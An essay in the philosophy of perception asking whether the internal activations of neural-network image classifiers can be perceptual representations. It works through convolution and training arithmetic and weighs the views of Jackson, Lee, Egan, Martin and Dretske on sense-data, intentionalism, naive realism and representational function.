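# Can the internal states of artificial systems be perceptual representations?

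## What is being asked, and what an image classifier computes

A perceptual representation is a state that a perceiver is in when she sees, hears or feels something, and that represents the thing as being a certain way, such as red, round and within reach. It can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. Most theorists of cognition explain what human minds do by appeal to representations, as Egan notes in *How to Think about Mental Content*. Researchers use the same vocabulary for image classifiers, which are programs that take an image and output a score for each of a fixed set of labels. They say that a program "detects" fur or "encodes" a curve. Whether these descriptions are literally true, and whether any internal state of such a program could be a perceptual representation, are questions in the philosophy of perception. They are hard to answer partly because philosophers disagree about what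 perception is in people.

A person looks at a photograph of a tomato and says "tomato". A classifier given the same photograph outputs "tomato". Both cases involve four distinct things. The first is the tomato that was photographed. The second is the proximal stimulus, meaning whatever reaches the sensor, which is a pattern of light on each retina for the person and a grid of numbers, the pixel values, for the classifier. The third is the internal state that the stimulus causes, which is activity in the person's visual system and another, much larger set of numbers in the classifier. The fourth is the verdict, which is the person's judgement or the classifier's top-scoring label.

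The question is about the program's internal state, which is easily confused with its verdict or the stimulus. A correct verdict is weak evidence of perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes a deaf person who is ready to believe that music is playing next door because someone told her so. She may well be right, but she does not hear the music. People do not see their own retinal images. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* treats these images and the rest of the physiology as links in the causal chain by which people see cups and stars, not as further things that people attend to. Similarly, the program computes on pixel values, but it does not follow that it perceives pixels, if it perceives anything.

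### From pixels to a label

Most of the classifiers at issue are deep neural networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes such a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. Each unit combines its inputs, transforms the result and passes on a number, called its activation. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each early unit takes in only a small patch of the image and multiplies it by a small grid of weights called a filter.

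Suppose that pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that a patch three pixels square is dark except for its right-hand column:

```
  patch          filter
0   0   1      −1   0   +1
0   0   1      −1   0   +1
0   0   1      −1   0   +1
```

The unit multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds up the nine products. The top row gives 0 × (−1) + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the other two rows give the same, so the activation is 3. Halving the light lowers the bright column to 0.5 and the activation to 1.5. A patch of even brightness gives 0 however bright it is, because the two outer columns cancel. A patch that is bright on the left gives −3, which most networks of this kind then replace with 0. So this unit's activation measures how much brighter the right column is than the left.

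It does not measure anything else. An activation of 1.5 could come from a sharp edge in half the light or from an edge half as sharp in full light, and nothing in the number separates the two. (Human vision often does separate such cases, and perceptual constancy is the name for that capacity.)

The program applies the same nine weights at every position, so an image 100 pixels square yields a map of 98 × 98 activations from this one filter. A layer contains many filters, each of which produces its own map. The next layer takes those maps as its input, so its units can respond to combinations of features, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. In later layers, each unit's activation depends on a larger part of the image. The last layer has one unit per label, and that unit's activation is the label's score. A standard formula turns the scores into shares by raising *e* to each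 score and dividing each result by their total. If the only labels are "tomato", "apple" and "ball", and they score 4, 2 and 1, their shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The weights in the filter above were picked by hand for the example, but in a real network they are set by training. They start out more or less random, and the program processes an image that a person has labelled. A formula then measures how bad the result was, commonly as minus the logarithm of the share that went to the correct label. For the scores above, this loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a tomato and 2.17 if it shows an apple. The training procedure works out which way a tiny change to each weight would move the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with more images. AlexNet, the network that made the method famous in 2012, learned from 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.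 On 50,000 new images, the correct label was missing from its top five 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, according to Wichmann and Geirhos. By the time they wrote, the best programs had error rates below 1%.

The same paper contains a warning about the word "neural", because the units are a highly simplified version of real neurons. It concluded that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. But that conclusion is about likeness to human behaviour, and a state could represent a tomato even if the system it belongs to didn't make the mistakes people make.

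### Carrying information and representing

Everything so far is engineering, and more of it would not answer the question. In *What is the problem of perception?*, Crane (2005) makes a parallel point about people: how the sense organs work is an empirical matter on which there is broad agreement, but explaining it leaves philosophical questions about perception open. The gap is clearer with a classifier, because anyone with access to the program can read every weight and activation and still wonder whether any of those numbers represents a tomato.

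One reason is that a state can carry information about something without representing it. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, and smoke carries information about fire. Egan contrasts cases like these with states that "can, and occasionally do, misrepresent", and she quotes Fred Dretske, who took the ability to misrepresent to be the mark of the kind of meaning worth explaining. When tree rings mislead someone about a tree's age, the person makes the mistake and the rings don't misrepresent anything. This can happen because, according to the Laboratory of Tree-Ring Research's *Ring-Growth Anomalies*, a tree sometimes grows no ring in a given year, at least in part of its trunk, and sometimes grows more than one, so a person who simply counts the rings will get the age wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perceptual content gives a similar example, in which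 a car in the driveway may mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is at home, but the car is not thereby inaccurate.

Is the activation of 3 more like the ring or more like a belief? It carries information about a difference in brightness. In ordinary photographs, such differences often fall at the edges of objects, so the activation also carries some information about edges. A shadow across a wall can also produce a 3, which is an error if the unit's function is to register where objects end, but not if its function is to register brightness differences. The arithmetic is the same either way, so calling the 3 an error requires some fact about what the state is for. Philosophers call this its representational function, and it might come from design, evolution or learning.

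Egan is sceptical that theories of vision need such a fact at their most basic level. Her example, from David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision, is a filter that calculates how sharply light intensity changes across the retinal image. She argues that the mathematical description is what identifies the device, and that the device would still compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently. By the same reasoning, "right column minus left column" is a complete account of the small filter, and "edge detector" is a comment on its usual surroundings. Noam Chomsky goes further and regards all talk of what a visual state is "of" as informal presentation. Egan does not go that far. If any state that mediates between input and output in an intelligent system counts as a representation, far too many things will qualify. Also, the abilities that the theory is meant to explain are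 ones we describe in terms of things in the world.

Her point seems right to me only about the filter. With a whole classifier, people are interested in its ability to tell tomatoes from apples, and nobody can state that ability without mentioning tomatoes.

A second distinction is between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as the ink on a map, and the content is how it represents things as being. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post addressed to people who study the insides of networks, applies this distinction to classifiers, where the candidate vehicles are the activations of units, or directions in the space of possible activations, and the candidate contents are dog heads, curves and fur. The post criticizes researchers' use of "feature" for both, sometimes within one paper, because it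 confuses what a network represents with which part of it does the representing. The vehicle need not resemble what it represents. An activation can represent red without being red, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink. Within the theory of content, Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, also separates what makes something a representation at all from what gives it its particular content. A classifier's states might therefore represent something even if nobody could say whether it was tomatoes or red round patches.

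### What the theories of perception imply

Philosophers disagree about the nature of perception, and this affects what "perceptual" means here. Crane traces the disagreement to a conflict among four claims about conscious perception that most people would accept. First, we perceive ordinary objects, which exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Second, what an experience is like depends partly on its object, so if a red tomato were green, the experience of seeing it would differ. Third, a person can hallucinate a tomato and be unable to tell this from seeing one. Fourth, if two experiences are indistinguishable to the person who has them, they are experiences of the same kind. These claims cannot all be true, because seeing a tomato would then depend on a tomato while a hallucination of the same kind would not. The main theories of perception differ over which claim to reject.

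Sense-datum theorists deny that we directly perceive ordinary objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), their argument starts from the principle that if something looks yellow to you, you are aware of something yellow. When a white wall looks yellow in odd lighting, the yellow thing cannot be the wall, so it must be a sense-datum, an item that really has the colour that appears. Most later versions of the theory treat sense-data as dependent on the mind. The theorists then extend this account from illusions to ordinary seeing. Critics reply that the principle begs the question, and that sense-data are hard to fit into a physical world because nothing in the brain is yellow when someone looks at a yellow cup. On this account, a classifier would have to be aware of a red item to perceive a tomato, but an activation is a number and so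 is not red. Whether an activation could still serve as a sense-datum would have to be judged against a detailed theory such as Frank Jackson's.

Adverbialists do not posit inner objects. They say that someone who sees a tomato senses redly and roundly, where the adverbs describe how she senses, not a red thing that she senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with saying that David Beckham has a beautiful free kick, which means that he takes free kicks beautifully, not that he owns a kick. Jackson objected that "brownly, squarely, greenly and triangularly" fits a brown square beside a green triangle just as well as a green square beside a brown triangle. If adverbialism is correct, an activation pattern has roughly the right form to be a perceptual state, since it is a way in which the network is modified. But on early versions of the view, such modifications are neither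 accurate nor inaccurate, and only beliefs can be mistaken. A classifier's states might then have the form of perceptual states without representing anything. A related view, which Pautz examines in *The Internal State View*, identifies an experience with a state of the brain. Pautz notes that a robot could in principle have this state on the version of the view that takes it to be something more abstract, but not on the version that takes it to be biological.

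The question makes most sense on a third view, called intentionalism or representationalism, on which perceptual states have accuracy conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on content compares the content of an experience to the contents of a newspaper rather than those of a bucket. The content is what the experience conveys, and the experience is accurate if things are as it conveys them to be. Seeing a tomato and hallucinating one can have the same content, but in the hallucination that content is false of the scene. An experience can also convey something the person doesn't believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Many intentionalists also hold that a person can see a thing as having some feature without possessing the concepts she would need to believe that it does. If so, a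 classifier isn't disqualified by lacking the concept of a tomato. The view does not supply a test for when a state is *perceptual*, since beliefs and thoughts also have accuracy conditions. Someone who shows that an activation represents a tomato still has to show that it does so in the way that seeing does.

Naive realists would reject the question as posed. They hold that seeing a tomato is a relation to it, and that the tomato is part of the experience, much as both spouses are part of a marriage. Such an experience can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a picture of the tomato could be. Charles Travis, who takes this view furthest, holds that accuracy is at issue only when someone takes what she sees to be a certain way. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and take them to be having an affair, you may be wrong about the affair, but there was no error in your seeing them.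 Other naive realists allow that experiences have content, provided that the relation to the object is more basic and that content isn't used to explain what the relation explains.

Naive realists usually deny that hallucination is the same kind of event as seeing, however alike the two seem. On this view, called disjunctivism, an experience as of a tomato is either a seeing of one or a mere hallucination. The standard objection is that the same immediate cause should have the same kind of effect, so if a scientist produced in you exactly the brain state that a tomato would have produced, you should have the same kind of experience. M. G. F. Martin replies that the tomato is a constituent of the seeing as well as one of its causes, so there can be no event of that kind without a tomato. His opponents can reply that whatever goes on in the hallucination requires only the brain state, so it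 also goes on in the seeing. If it explains how things seem in the hallucination, the relation to the tomato seems unnecessary to explain how they seem in the seeing. Martin answers that such a hallucination consists only in the person being unable to tell it from seeing by introspection. Because this explanation depends on the notion of seeing, it cannot make seeing redundant. Critics have objected that this says too little about what hallucination is.

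A classifier meets the condition of the causal argument exactly. If a computer-generated picture has the same pixel values as the photograph, every activation will be the same, because the program computes activations from pixel values alone. Anyone who thinks that perceptual states are internal states will conclude that the program is in the same perceptual state both times, or in none. The naive realist will say that only the internal processing is the same. She does not think that human seeing consists in an inner state, so she has no reason to look for machine seeing among activations. She would ask whether a classifier can be related to a tomato in the way that a person who sees it is. She might accept that an activation represents a tomato but deny that this makes it part of perceiving one.

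Those who think of perception as representation disagree about what a state needs beyond varying with the stimulus. One proposed condition is that it depend on a sentient creature, one capable of having experiences, as sense-data do. Another is that it have the function of representing something. A speedometer gets this function from its designer, and a network might get it from training. The system should also use the state, as classifiers may use the curve detectors inside them. The state must be capable of error, and a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin lets us ask exactly what a classifier has got wrong. Tyler Burge requires perceptual constancy, which one can test for in networks that name the colours of surfaces. Two further conditions are that the state refer to objects rather than scattered features, an issue raised by partly hidden shapes, and that it belong to perceiving rather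 than judging, an issue raised by programs that answer questions about pictures. The last condition is consciousness. People with blindsight respond correctly to things they report not seeing, which gives some reason to doubt that perception requires consciousness. Surveys that ask whether a robot sees red test whether people without a theory would require it.

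## Jackson's sense-data: could an activation be one?

Sense-datum theory offers the most direct reason to think that perception requires a sentient creature, because most versions hold that the things we directly perceive exist only in minds. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson defended the theory in *Perception: A Representative Theory* (1977), long after it had gone out of fashion, and later gave it up. The account of the book given here comes from later writers who summarise its argument and quote a few sentences.

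### From seeing a tomato to seeing something mental

Jackson starts from the fact that people see some things in virtue of seeing others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* gives the example of a table, which you see in virtue of seeing the part of its surface that faces you. The table is therefore a mediate object of sight. An immediate object is one that a person sees, but not in virtue of seeing anything else. A reader's blog post about *Perception* quotes this as Jackson's definition of a visual sense-datum.

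The definition does not require sense-data to be mental. It allows that what you immediately see when you look at a tomato is the front of the tomato's skin. G. E. Moore, one of the philosophers who introduced the term early in the twentieth century, never decided whether sense-data were usually parts of the surfaces of physical objects.

*Seeing Objects and Surfaces, and the 'In Virtue Of' Relation* (2004) also questions the example of the table, objecting that seeing part of an object is already seeing the object, so there is nothing indirect about it. Similarly, someone who touches the handle of a cup touches the cup. Jackson could reply that the objection doesn't apply to the sense-data he ends up with, since a mental image is not part of a tomato. But then he needs a better example of seeing one thing in virtue of seeing another. Seeing a tomato in virtue of seeing a photograph of it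 would work, but this seems to be a special case rather than what normally happens when people look at tomatoes.

Jackson's relation holds between one case of seeing and another, so it differs from the relation between layers in a classifier, where each layer's activations depend on those of the layer before. That dependence between numbers doesn't show that there is any seeing in the program.

Jackson next turned to the word "looks", which he thought had three uses. In the epistemic use, a speaker reports what her evidence suggests. Someone who notices empty crates beside a greenhouse may say that it looks as if the tomatoes are ripe, even if she hasn't seen a tomato. In the comparative use, something looks like a tomato if it looks the way tomatoes usually look. In the phenomenal use, "it looks red" describes how the thing appears to the speaker, whatever her evidence suggests about its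 real colour. Jackson limited this use to a small vocabulary that includes words for colour and shape, while others think it allows a much wider range of words. According to the blog post, he wanted the study of language to help decide whether believing in sense-data was reasonable and how to state the theory, but he did not expect it to prove that they exist.

People also say that a picture looks like a tomato to a classifier. This can be read along the lines of the comparative use, as saying that the picture puts the program into the kind of state that pictures of tomatoes usually put it into. It can also be read as something like the epistemic use, if a share of 0.84 for "tomato" measures evidence. But Jackson's argument needs the phenomenal use, and neither reading gives any reason to think that things look red to the program in that sense.

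When a tomato looks red to you in the phenomenal sense, sense-datum theorists conclude that you see something red, even if the tomato is really green. An old argument for this step, which goes back to David Hume, is that a table seems to shrink as you walk away from it while the real table stays the same size, so you must be aware of an image of the table. The encyclopedia lists Jackson himself among the critics of this reasoning. The table may merely appear to shrink. J. L. Austin similarly argued that when a church is camouflaged to look like a barn, we see a church that looks like a barn, not an immaterial barn.

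The argument from hallucination supports the theory better, and the encyclopedia counts Jackson among those who relied on it. In its example, Sally sees a pineapple, while Sam hallucinates one because scientists have put his brain into the same state as hers. There is no pineapple near Sam, so it seems he must be aware of a mental image caused by his brain state. If the same immediate cause has the same kind of effect, Sally must be aware of an image too.

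The weak point is the claim that Sam must be aware of something. An intentionalist can say that he is in a state that falsely represents a pineapple, and that he is not aware of any object. Sally's state represents a pineapple truly, and she is aware of the pineapple. This reply also avoids Jackson's objection to adverbialists about the brown square and the green triangle, because a state can represent the square as brown and the triangle as green.

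A computer-generated picture can put a classifier into the same state as a photograph of a tomato does, but nobody concludes that the classifier is aware of an inner tomato. So neither the sameness of the internal state nor the absence of a tomato can explain why an inner object seems necessary in Sam's case. It seems necessary because Sam is having an experience in which something appears to him.

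Even if there really is something red that you see immediately, Jackson still has to show that it is mental. Scaruffi (2014), in *Frank Jackson*, a very short summary of the book, reports the argument that material things have no colour, so coloured sense-data are not material. A bookseller's page, Hive's *Perception*, likewise reports his view that external objects have only primary qualities, properties such as shape and size that physics also attributes to things. Even if material things have no colour, sense-data could be non-material without being mental. C. D. Broad, another early sense-datum theorist, thought that they were neither mental nor physical.

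If all immediate objects of sight are mental, then either only minds and their contents exist, which is idealism, or physical objects exist as well and sense-data represent them. Jackson called the second view Representationalism and argued that there was no good reason not to choose it. Macpherson (2014) points out in *Is the Sense-Data Theory a Representationalist Theory?* that the name is confusing because philosophers now use it mainly for intentionalism. In Jackson's 1977 theory, sense-data are what represent a tomato, and a sense-datum belongs to a particular tomato because the two are causally connected.

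A common objection is that this makes physical objects unknowable, since nobody can look past her sense-data to check the objects themselves. Jackson argued against this objection in the book. Andrew Lee, a later defender of sense-data, replies that a medium of representation need not prevent knowledge of what it represents. We learn about the subject of a documentary through pixels, for example. That seems to me a fair reply to the claim that a medium must prevent knowledge. It leaves open how we could find out that the medium is reliable, but other theories of perception face that problem too.

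### Depending on a sentient creature

None of these accounts of the book quotes a definition of "mental". One could close the gap left by Broad's view by saying that a thing is mental if it depends on sentient creatures. The meaning of "depends" determines whether an activation meets this condition.

It might mean that sentient creatures were needed to bring the thing about. An activation would then meet the definition, because people designed the network, took the photographs and wrote the labels. But so would a teaspoon or any other artefact, and teaspoons are not mental. A causal connection to sentient creatures is also the wrong kind of connection. A falling rock can cause a pain, and the pain is mental because some creature has it, whatever caused it.

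So it is more plausible that a mental thing cannot exist without a sentient creature to have it, as seems true of pains. According to the encyclopedia, sense-data are also usually thought to be unable to exist unperceived. Activations, however, can exist without a sentient creature to have them. A classifier can run all night in an empty building on pictures from an automatic camera and save its activations to disk. Unless the classifier is itself sentient, no sentient creature has those activations.

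Even a sentient classifier might have activations that fail the test. People have neural states that help regulate breathing and usually make no difference to what they experience, and a sentient classifier might have similar states. So knowing that it was sentient would not be enough, and we would need a further argument to show that a particular activation was part of an experience.

A thing can depend on a mind in more than one way. Sethi, in *Mind-Dependence in Berkeley and the Problem of Perception*, attributes to George Berkeley the view that colours and other sensible qualities depend on a mind because it perceives them, not because they inhere in it. On the traditional view, qualities inhere in the things they belong to, as roundness inheres in a ball. Sense-data are also supposed to depend on the mind by being perceived, whereas a person's *seeing* of a tomato depends on her because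 it is a state she is in. If a classifier were sentient and one of its activations were part of its experience, the activation would presumably be a state of the classifier, not something it perceived.

Jackson's sense-data are perceived objects, not perceptual states. They are red or round, and someone sees them. An activation is a number that a computer stores as a pattern of electrical charge, and it is neither red nor round. Researchers sometimes display activations as coloured maps, but the red is on the screen, and the researcher is the one who sees it. The later layers multiply and add the numbers that the earlier layers produce, but they don't see the earlier layers. An activation would therefore be a very poor candidate for one of Jackson's sense-data even if the classifier were sentient.

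But when you see a tomato, your perceptual state isn't red or round either, and you don't see that state. Lacking these properties therefore disqualifies an activation as a perceived object but not as a perceptual state. Scaruffi reports that, for Jackson, someone perceives an object when the object's action causes her to be in a perceptual state. The causal condition is easy to meet, because the tomato reflects light into a camera, the camera records pixel values, and the program computes activations from them. But this causal chain can't settle whether the resulting state is perceptual, since light from a tomato also affects photographic film.

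Jackson's 1977 book brings in the mind because it holds that we see red and round things that are not material. It gives anyone who doesn't believe in such things no reason to think that a perceptual state needs a sentient owner. Someone might still require sentience on the ground that all perceiving is conscious, but the book's argument doesn't establish that, and the evidence from blindsight may count against it.

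### Why Jackson gave up sense-data

Jackson is now best known for an argument about a scientist called Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that there are facts beyond the physical ones. Jackson rejected this argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. In *Mind and Illusion*, while explaining where the argument goes wrong, he also explains why he no longer believes in sense-data.

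The main reason is that experience represents things as being a certain way, and a red item in the mind would not do this just by being red. Jackson compares it to a colour sample. If you hold up a red card to show someone the colour of a car you remember, the card helps only because of how you are using it. You might have been showing her the one colour you were sure the car was not, or following a convention of holding up the complementary colour. So a person could be directly aware of something red without it conveying anything to her about the colour of objects around her.

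On his new view, the redness of an experience is what he calls an intensional property, not an instantiated one. An instantiated property is one that something actually has. When we call an experience an experience of red, we describe how things would have to be for it to be accurate, and there may be nothing red in the room or in the person's head. Jackson thinks people are convinced that Mary learns about a new property because they confuse the two. He even takes seriously the possibility that nothing is red, in which case all experiences of red are inaccurate. In 1977 he held that sense-data have colours and physical objects don't, but an intentionalist doesn't need anything to have them.

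Jackson's objection to his old theory also applies to classifiers. An activation might resemble a tomato in some respect, or go up when there is more red in the picture, and still, like the card, stand for the presence of red, for its absence or for nothing. What it stands for depends on something further, such as how the system uses it or what it is for.

Defenders of sense-datum theory always said that sense-data represent physical objects, and Macpherson agrees that in this respect the theory can count as a form of representationalism. Jackson objects that this has to be added to the theory, because being aware of a red item is not in itself representing anything. But Alex Byrne holds that the awareness of sense-data is itself a kind of representation, since sense-data seem a certain way to the person who has them. Bertrand Russell had called this awareness acquaintance, a simple relation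 to a thing. The relation can be neither accurate nor inaccurate, which makes it look unlike representation. Byrne replies that representation doesn't always require the possibility of error, because the belief that two and two make four represents something and cannot be false. Pautz objects that Byrne's understanding of "represent" makes it trivial that experiences represent.

Byrne's example gives only limited support to the idea that a classifier has representations. Someone who believes that two and two make four has many other beliefs that could be false, and can make mistakes in arithmetic using the same concepts. If none of a system's states could ever be in error, the example would give no reason to think that they represented anything.

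Once Jackson treats experience as a kind of representation, he has to say how it differs from belief, since a person with her eyes shut can believe that something red and round is in front of her. Many intentionalists answer that belief requires concepts and experience doesn't, but Jackson thinks this is a mistake. He argues that to represent a thing as a certain shade, a perceiver must discriminate and categorise it, and that doing so is already bringing it under a concept, even if she has no word for the shade and forgets it within seconds. This is a fairly low standard for having a concept, and a program that sorts pictures might come closer to meeting it than one would expect. Jackson's view also rules out arguing that a classifier perceives tomatoes on the ground that perceiving needs no concepts.

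Jackson holds that five features distinguish experience: it is rich, its richness is inextricable, it represents its subject immediately, it represents things as acting on the perceiver, and it has a particular effect on belief. One can ask how far a classifier has these features, though he did not propose them as a test for machines.

Visual experience represents colour, shape, location, extension, orientation and motion. A classifier that takes one still image at a time cannot detect motion. Its early layers respond to differences of brightness and colour at many places and in many orientations, so if these activations represent anything, they represent a lot. The last layer carries much less detail, since a score for "tomato" leaves out where the tomato is and which way up it is.

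Jackson uses "inextricable" to mean that the aspects of an experience cannot be separated as the parts of a sentence can. You can delete "red" from "it is red and round", but you cannot see a shape without seeing some colour, if black, white and grey count as colours. The small filter described earlier has something like this feature, since it cannot register a vertical edge without registering a difference in brightness at a particular place, but the label scores again lack it.

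Someone who reads a note saying that there is a tomato in the kitchen represents the tomato by representing marks on paper. Jackson calls seeing a tomato immediate because it doesn't depend on representing something else in this way. He adds that immediacy can be acquired. Someone who explores a hole with a stick at first attends to the pressure on her hand, but with practice comes to feel the shape of the thing at the other end. Training a neural network is comparable only if the network's states represented pixel values before they came to represent things like tomatoes. The network certainly computes from pixel values, but a system can compute from something without representing it, as the visual system does with the retinal image.

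The causal feature is harder for a classifier to have. When you hear a sound behind you and to the left, you hear it as coming from there, and vision likewise represents things as being in the places from which they affect you. A tomato in a photograph affects the classifier's activations through the camera, but it is hard to see which activations could represent this fact. An ordinary classifier has no use for information about where it is in relation to the tomato, though a robot that had to reach for one might.

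The last feature is the effect of experience on belief. Jackson claims that what a person believes after an experience depends on both the experience and her earlier beliefs. He doesn't claim that people always believe what they see, since the Müller-Lyer illusion is a counterexample. A trained classifier has nothing that corresponds to the earlier beliefs, because its weights are fixed and the same picture always produces the same scores. Training provides a closer parallel, since the new weights depend on the old weights, the activations and the correct label. But calling a weight a belief would stretch the word well beyond its usual meaning, and the parallel holds only during training.

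An ordinary classifier therefore has some of the features Jackson describes, mostly in its earlier layers, but lacks the two that involve a perceiver with a place in the world and beliefs about it. This means his later theory gives little support to the claim that the classifier's states are perceptual. It doesn't prove that they aren't, because he offers the features as an account of what is distinctive about our experience, and simpler creatures might perceive with fewer of them.

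The later theory also reverses the relation between representation and sentience. If a state represents in the right way and plays the right role, Jackson says, "we get the phenomenology for free". A machine with such states would have experiences because of how it represented things, and nobody would have to establish first that it was sentient. This won't satisfy anyone who doubts that such representation is enough for experience, a doubt that Jackson originally meant the case of Mary to support.

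### Sense-data as states of the brain

Jackson gave up sense-data because being aware of a coloured item seemed to him to leave out representation. Andrew Lee, in *A Theory of Sense-Data* (2024), keeps sense-data and holds that they do the representing. Lee reports that fewer than 1% of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted sense-datum theory and a further 5% leaned towards it.

His case for sense-data is a version of the argument from hallucination. Whenever you have a perceptual experience, he holds, some particular thing is present to you, even when you are hallucinating and nothing suitable is in your surroundings. A hallucination can also feel exactly like a perception, and experiences that feel exactly alike are of the same basic kind. So what is present to you in ordinary perception is not the tomato either. Lee aims to show that someone who accepts these premises can have a credible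 theory. He doesn't try to persuade people who reject them, such as intentionalists, who deny the claim about particular things.

Lee proposes that sense-data are neural states that a person accesses from the inside, which he calls first-person presentations of neural states. Byrne notes in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities* that philosophers have often posited qualities of experiences and of sense-data in addition to the colours and shapes of external objects, and Lee does this deliberately. He holds that tomatoes are red, but that the sense-data by which we perceive them are not red and have a different quality, which he writes as "red★".

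This gives Lee an answer to an old objection about where sense-data are. If a person who hallucinates a tomato is aware of something red, we should be able to say where the red thing is, but there may be nothing red in the room or in her head. Some theorists put it in a private mental space, which makes its relation to the brain obscure. Lee says that the sense-datum is in her head, because it is a neural state, and that it is red★, so it would not look red to a surgeon. It can also have a position in her visual field, just as a princess in a video game is in a virtual castle and may also be a data structure in the computer's memory.

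It may sound like a category mistake to say that a neural state is red★, or that a sense-datum fires at a certain rate. Lee points out that anyone who identifies experiences with physical states faces the same puzzle, and he leaves two answers open. One is that a fact about red★ is a physical fact that seems different to someone who is in that state. The other is that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of neural states, and red★ belongs to their intrinsic nature. Neither answer is specific to sense-data, which suggests that Lee's theory is no worse off than others here but doesn't solve the puzzle.

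Lee's largest departure from the 1977 theory is to treat sense-data as vehicles of perception rather than its objects, so that we perceive tomatoes *with* them. He compares this to looking at a photograph, when you attend to the scene and not the print, but adds that the comparison is imperfect because you do see the print and you don't see your sense-data. The distinction helps explain vague experiences, such as seeing the colour of something at the edge of vision. An impressionist painting may leave it unclear what scene it shows, even though every patch of paint is definite. Similarly, the activation of 1.5 in the earlier example was exact but left open whether the edge was faint or the light was dim.

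This theory removes most of the reasons for refusing to call an activation a sense-datum. The activation doesn't have to be red or round, and nothing has to see it. Lee writes about neural states, but he says in a note that nothing essential depends on this and that someone who prefers functional states can translate his claims. A functional state is defined by what it does, whatever the system is made of, so a computer could in principle have one. Lee also suggests that sense-data represent as pictures do, with parts that correspond to parts of what they represent, and a filter's activation map keeps the spatial arrangement of the image.

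To be a sense-datum, an activation would still have to be present to someone from the inside. Lee does not decide whether a sense-datum is the first-person presentation or the state that is presented. If it is the state, a classifier that isn't sentient might contain states much like the ones that serve as sense-data in people, though Lee would not call them sense-data while no subject had first-person access to them. If it is the presentation, such a classifier contains nothing like a sense-datum. Both versions require a sentient creature, but the requirement concerns access to the state, not what the state is made of or what it represents. This makes the requirement hard to check. Lee notes that anyone can in principle observe a person's neural states by looking at her brain, while only she has them as sense-data. Similarly, an engineer could print out every activation in a classifier without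 being able to observe whether any subject has first-person access to them.

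## A speedometer and a trained network: where representational functions come from

A red card shows someone the colour of a car only if a person is using it for that, and an activation seems to need a similar purpose. The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain what gives something such a purpose, starting with simple instruments. As McIntyre explains in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, Dretske's basic idea was that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating, or providing information about, that property. A speedometer has the function of indicating a car's speed. If the needle sticks at 50 while the car is parked, it no longer indicates the speed but still has that function, so it misrepresents the car as moving. The noise of the tyres also gets louder as the car speeds up, but it does not have the function of indicating speed and so, like tree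 rings, cannot misrepresent anything.

### Functions from people and functions from nature

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske distinguished conventional representations from natural ones. A conventional representation, such as a speedometer, gets its function from people, while a natural one has a function that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* reports Dretske's view that the senses have the biological function of providing information, which makes their states natural representations. Philosophers who appeal to biological functions usually take a thing's functions to be the effects for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, one function of which is to secrete melatonin. The gland had this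 function long before anyone knew about it.

Dretske's second distinction is between systemic functions, which a system has from the start, and acquired functions, which it gets by learning. An instrument can illustrate the difference, although both of its functions are conventional. Suppose a dial shows how fast a car's axle is turning. At ten turns a second, a car with tyres 2 metres in circumference travels at 72 kilometres an hour, and one with 1.8-metre tyres travels at about 65. The maker gives the dial the function of indicating the axle's rate of turning. If the owner of each car then marks speeds on the dial to suit the tyres, the same needle position gets a further function, which is to indicate 72 kilometres an hour in the first car and 65 in the second.

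In people, evolution supplies the systemic functions, such as indicating colours and shapes. Learning adds acquired functions, so that the look of a tomato can come to indicate that it is ripe. Dretske identified experience with systemic representation and treated acquired representation as a matter of judgement. A gardener and a small child may therefore have the same experience of a tomato, though only the gardener judges it to be ripe.

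This explains why Dretske denied experience to the speedometer. Representing something is easy and doesn't require experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) points out that one can represent red by saying the word aloud, by sending it in Morse code or by pointing to a colour chip. Dretske required an experience to be a natural, systemic representation that comes from a sense and supplies information to a creature that can learn from it and act on it. The speedometer's function is conventional, and the device has no beliefs or needs for the information to serve.

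On Dretske's account of experience, two devices could be physically identical, yet only the one whose states got their functions from the right history would have experiences. Dretske accepted surprising consequences of this kind, which many other philosophers reject. But his account of representation doesn't depend on his account of experience, so someone can use it to ask whether an activation represents a tomato without deciding whether his account of experience is right.

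### One step of training

A classifier's designers don't choose the functions of its internal states one by one, as a speedometer's designer can. They build it to sort people's pictures, which makes it look conventional at first, but training sets its weights. A network with one input and one weight is enough to show how. The input is 1 if a picture contains a large red patch and 0 if it doesn't. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the score for "tomato". The target is 1 if a person has labelled the picture "tomato" and 0 if not.

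```
output     = 1 / (1 + e^(−weight × input))
new weight = old weight + rate × (target − output) × input
```

The second line is the training method described earlier, applied to this simple case. The engineer chooses the rate, which controls the size of each step. Suppose the rate is 1 and the weight starts at 0. The first picture has a red patch and the label "tomato", so the input and the target are both 1. The output is 0.5, which is too low by 0.5, so the weight rises to 0.5. If the program processes the same picture again, the output will be about 0.62.

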